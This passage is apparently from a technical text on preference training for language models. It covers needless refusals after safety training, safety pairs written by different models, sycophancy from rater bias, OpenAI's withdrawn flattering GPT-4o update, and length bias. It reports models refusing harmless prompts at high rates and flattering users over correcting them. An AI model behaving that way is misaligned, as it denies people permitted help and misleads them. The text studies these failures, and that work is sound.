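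The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts. For example, it changed a prompt asking how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office into one asking how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely. The researchers then produced versions that were progressively less like the original prompts.

Researchers tested a version of Llama 3 that had been modified to rarely refuse requests. Before safety training, it refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites most similar to harmful prompts. After training only on harmful prompts and refusals, it refused all of these and 96.4% of the least similar rewrites. When harmless examples received 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71.4% of the most similar rewrites and 45.4% of the least similar ones.

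The researchers then trained on 248 harmless prompts made from these rewrites, in place of about 22,000 general instructions. The table averages their results over five sets of harmless prompts and three sets of harmful ones.

| Model and harmless training data | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no safety training | 6.5% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3, 22,000 general prompts | 89.6% | 0.5% |
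| Llama 3, 248 matched prompts | 28.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, no safety training | 3.9% | 85.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 22,000 general prompts | 67.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 248 matched prompts | 28.5% | 3.2% |

Training on matched examples cut needless refusals by more than half on both models, even with nearly 90 times fewer harmless examples. The improvement must therefore come from the content of the examples, since the dataset was not larger. Both models still refused far more harmless prompts than before safety training, and Qwen refused 75% of one set of these prompts designed to resemble harmful requests.

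The general prompts were also an unusually weak comparison. With them, Llama 3 refused 96% of grade-school mathematics problems, which no developer would accept in a released assistant. The researchers identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they would have missed evasive answers without such a phrase. They also trained on single answers instead of preference pairs. A developer could apply the same idea to pairs by matching each harmful prompt with a similarly worded harmless one, and preferring a refusal for the first and an answer for the second.

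### Safety pairs written by several models

The source of the responses can affect safety as well. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, used DPO to train six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They kept the same 10,000 safety prompts and changed who wrote the responses:

- The model being trained wrote all the responses, and a reward model picked the best and worst.
- Six or eleven different models wrote the responses, and a reward model again picked the best and worst.
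- GPT-4o, a larger open model or an existing human-labelled dataset supplied the chosen response, and the model being trained wrote the rejected one.

In a test with 100 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, models trained on their own responses were the safest. Models trained on a pool of several models' responses came next, and models that learned to prefer GPT-4o's or a larger model's answers to their own were the least safe.

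The same ways of building pairs gave almost identical results on general knowledge and reasoning. For each of three models, the average scores differed by no more than two points. The paper's summary says that using responses from several models improves general performance, but these results don't support that.

Wang and colleagues think the models learned to recognise the source of a response instead of what made it safe. When GPT-4o wrote every chosen response, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, whereas it fell slowly with the model's own responses. A simple classifier could also easily separate GPT-4o's chosen responses from the rejected ones.

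This is a serious problem because easy pairs soon have little effect on training. If GPT-4o's style alone creates an implied reward gap of 5, the pair's correction is about one seventy-fifth as large as at a gap of zero, even if the model hasn't learned why the chosen response was safe.

Comparing the model's own responses with the pools is fairest, because a reward model chose the pairs in both cases. When the chosen response came automatically from a stronger model, nobody checked that it was safer than the rejected one. The variants that included this check would help separate the effect of wrong labels from that of style.

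The safety test also can't detect needless refusals, since an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score. General tests of knowledge and common sense might not reveal the problem either. *AutoMixAlign*'s near-perfect results on toxic language have the same weakness. A developer who adopts self-written safety pairs because of these results should also test the assistant on harmless prompts.

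### How a small preference for agreement grows

A data mixture can contain a preference for flattery even if no one labelled flattery as a goal. Suppose a nervous speaker shares a draft with a factual error and asks whether it is ready. If raters sometimes prefer a reply that praises the draft to one that points out the error, the reward model learns to give replies extra reward for praise.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested which features of a response, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, predicted people's choices in HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons. Agreement with the user's views was among the strongest predictors. They also found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen, so the data favored both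 qualities, and the balance between them depended on training.

A preference too slight to notice when reading individual pairs can have a large, obvious effect on how a policy behaves in conversation. If judges choose the agreeable reply 55% of the time, its reward bonus is $\log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20$. In the exact solution to the PPO objective with $\beta = 0.1$, this multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by $e^{0.20/0.1}$, or about 7.4. An SFT model that agreed half the time would become a policy that agreed 88% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of the exact solution, and other parts of the reward may favour the honest reply.

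### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

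OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It added that user ratings can favour more agreeable responses. This case mixed several rewards, but the effect is similar to changing the weights of several preference datasets.

Suppose the main reward is 0.5 higher for the honest reply to the nervous speaker than for the flattering one, while the user-feedback reward is 0.8 higher for the flattering reply. If the feedback counts half as much as the main reward, the honest reply still leads by 0.1. If they count equally, the flattering reply leads by 0.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution would multiply the odds of the honest reply by 2.7 in the first case and by 0.05 in the second. A developer could therefore raise the weight of user feedback in several steps without trouble, then see a sudden change at the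 next step.

OpenAI released the model after its automated evaluations looked good and users in a limited comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery. The comparison relied on users' reactions, so it could have the same bias as the new reward.

In this incident, a combination of changes produced behavior that OpenAI didn't intend. It's unclear how much the thumbs-up data contributed, because OpenAI didn't publish results with each change removed in turn. A more direct test would be to retrain the model with the feedback reward at several weights and measure how often each version corrected a user's mistake.

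### How preference data makes answers longer

Preference data often favours longer answers, partly because the extra length can be useful, as when a recipe includes all its steps. But if the longer answer in a training pair is usually the better one, a reward model can learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing.

Bai and colleagues found a failure of this kind in a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. One test question asked how a US presidential election works. In one reply, the assistant admitted that it didn't know and suggested a web search. The other reply gave a detailed explanation with subtle mistakes, such as saying that there are 270 electors in all. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win.) The reward models gave the longer, incorrect reply a much higher score. Its confident tone may have mattered as much as its length. The reward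 models were also trained on text written by language models, whereas people wrote both of these replies for the test.

The effect on a policy can be estimated in the same way as for flattery. Suppose the lengths of an SFT model's answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 300 tokens and a standard deviation $s$ of 100. If the reward increases by $b$ for every extra token, the exact solution to the PPO objective moves the mean by

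$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = \frac{b\,s^2}{\beta}$$

If judges prefer an answer that is 100 tokens longer 55% of the time, and quality doesn't depend on length, then $b$ is about 0.002. With $\beta = 0.1$, the average answer grows by 200 tokens, from 300 to 500. Mixing in pairs whose judges don't care about length reduces the effect:

| Share of pairs from length-biased judges | How often an answer 100 tokens longer wins | Added length |
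|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55% | 200 tokens |
| 80% | 54% | 160 tokens |
| 50% | 52.5% | 100 tokens |
| 20% | 51% | 40 tokens |

These figures probably overstate the growth in a real assistant, because training rarely reaches the exact solution and people don't keep preferring longer answers indefinitely. They still show why the mixture weights matter, since under proportional mixing a large dataset with a mild length bias could affect the assistant's answers more than a small dataset with a strong one.

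The same bias is hard to see in average response lengths. Under the DPO formula of Pan, Cai and colleagues, if the lengths of chosen and rejected answers have the same spread as the SFT model's, the policy's average length changes by the average length difference between chosen and rejected answers, divided by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, chosen answers that are only 20 tokens longer on average would produce a 200-token increase.

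Developers can reduce the bias toward long answers by removing pairs in which the chosen answer is much longer, or by adding pairs in which a concise answer beats a padded one. Removing pairs could discard examples where the extra detail was useful, so adding pairs is safer if the developer has the budget to collect them. A developer using PPO can instead compare several responses to the same prompt and give a small bonus to the shorter ones. Restricting the bonus to responses that score well avoids rewarding empty replies.

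Any of these corrections can look like a loss of quality if the judge also prefers long answers. A developer should therefore compare models on length-controlled scores, or ask people to judge answers of similar length.
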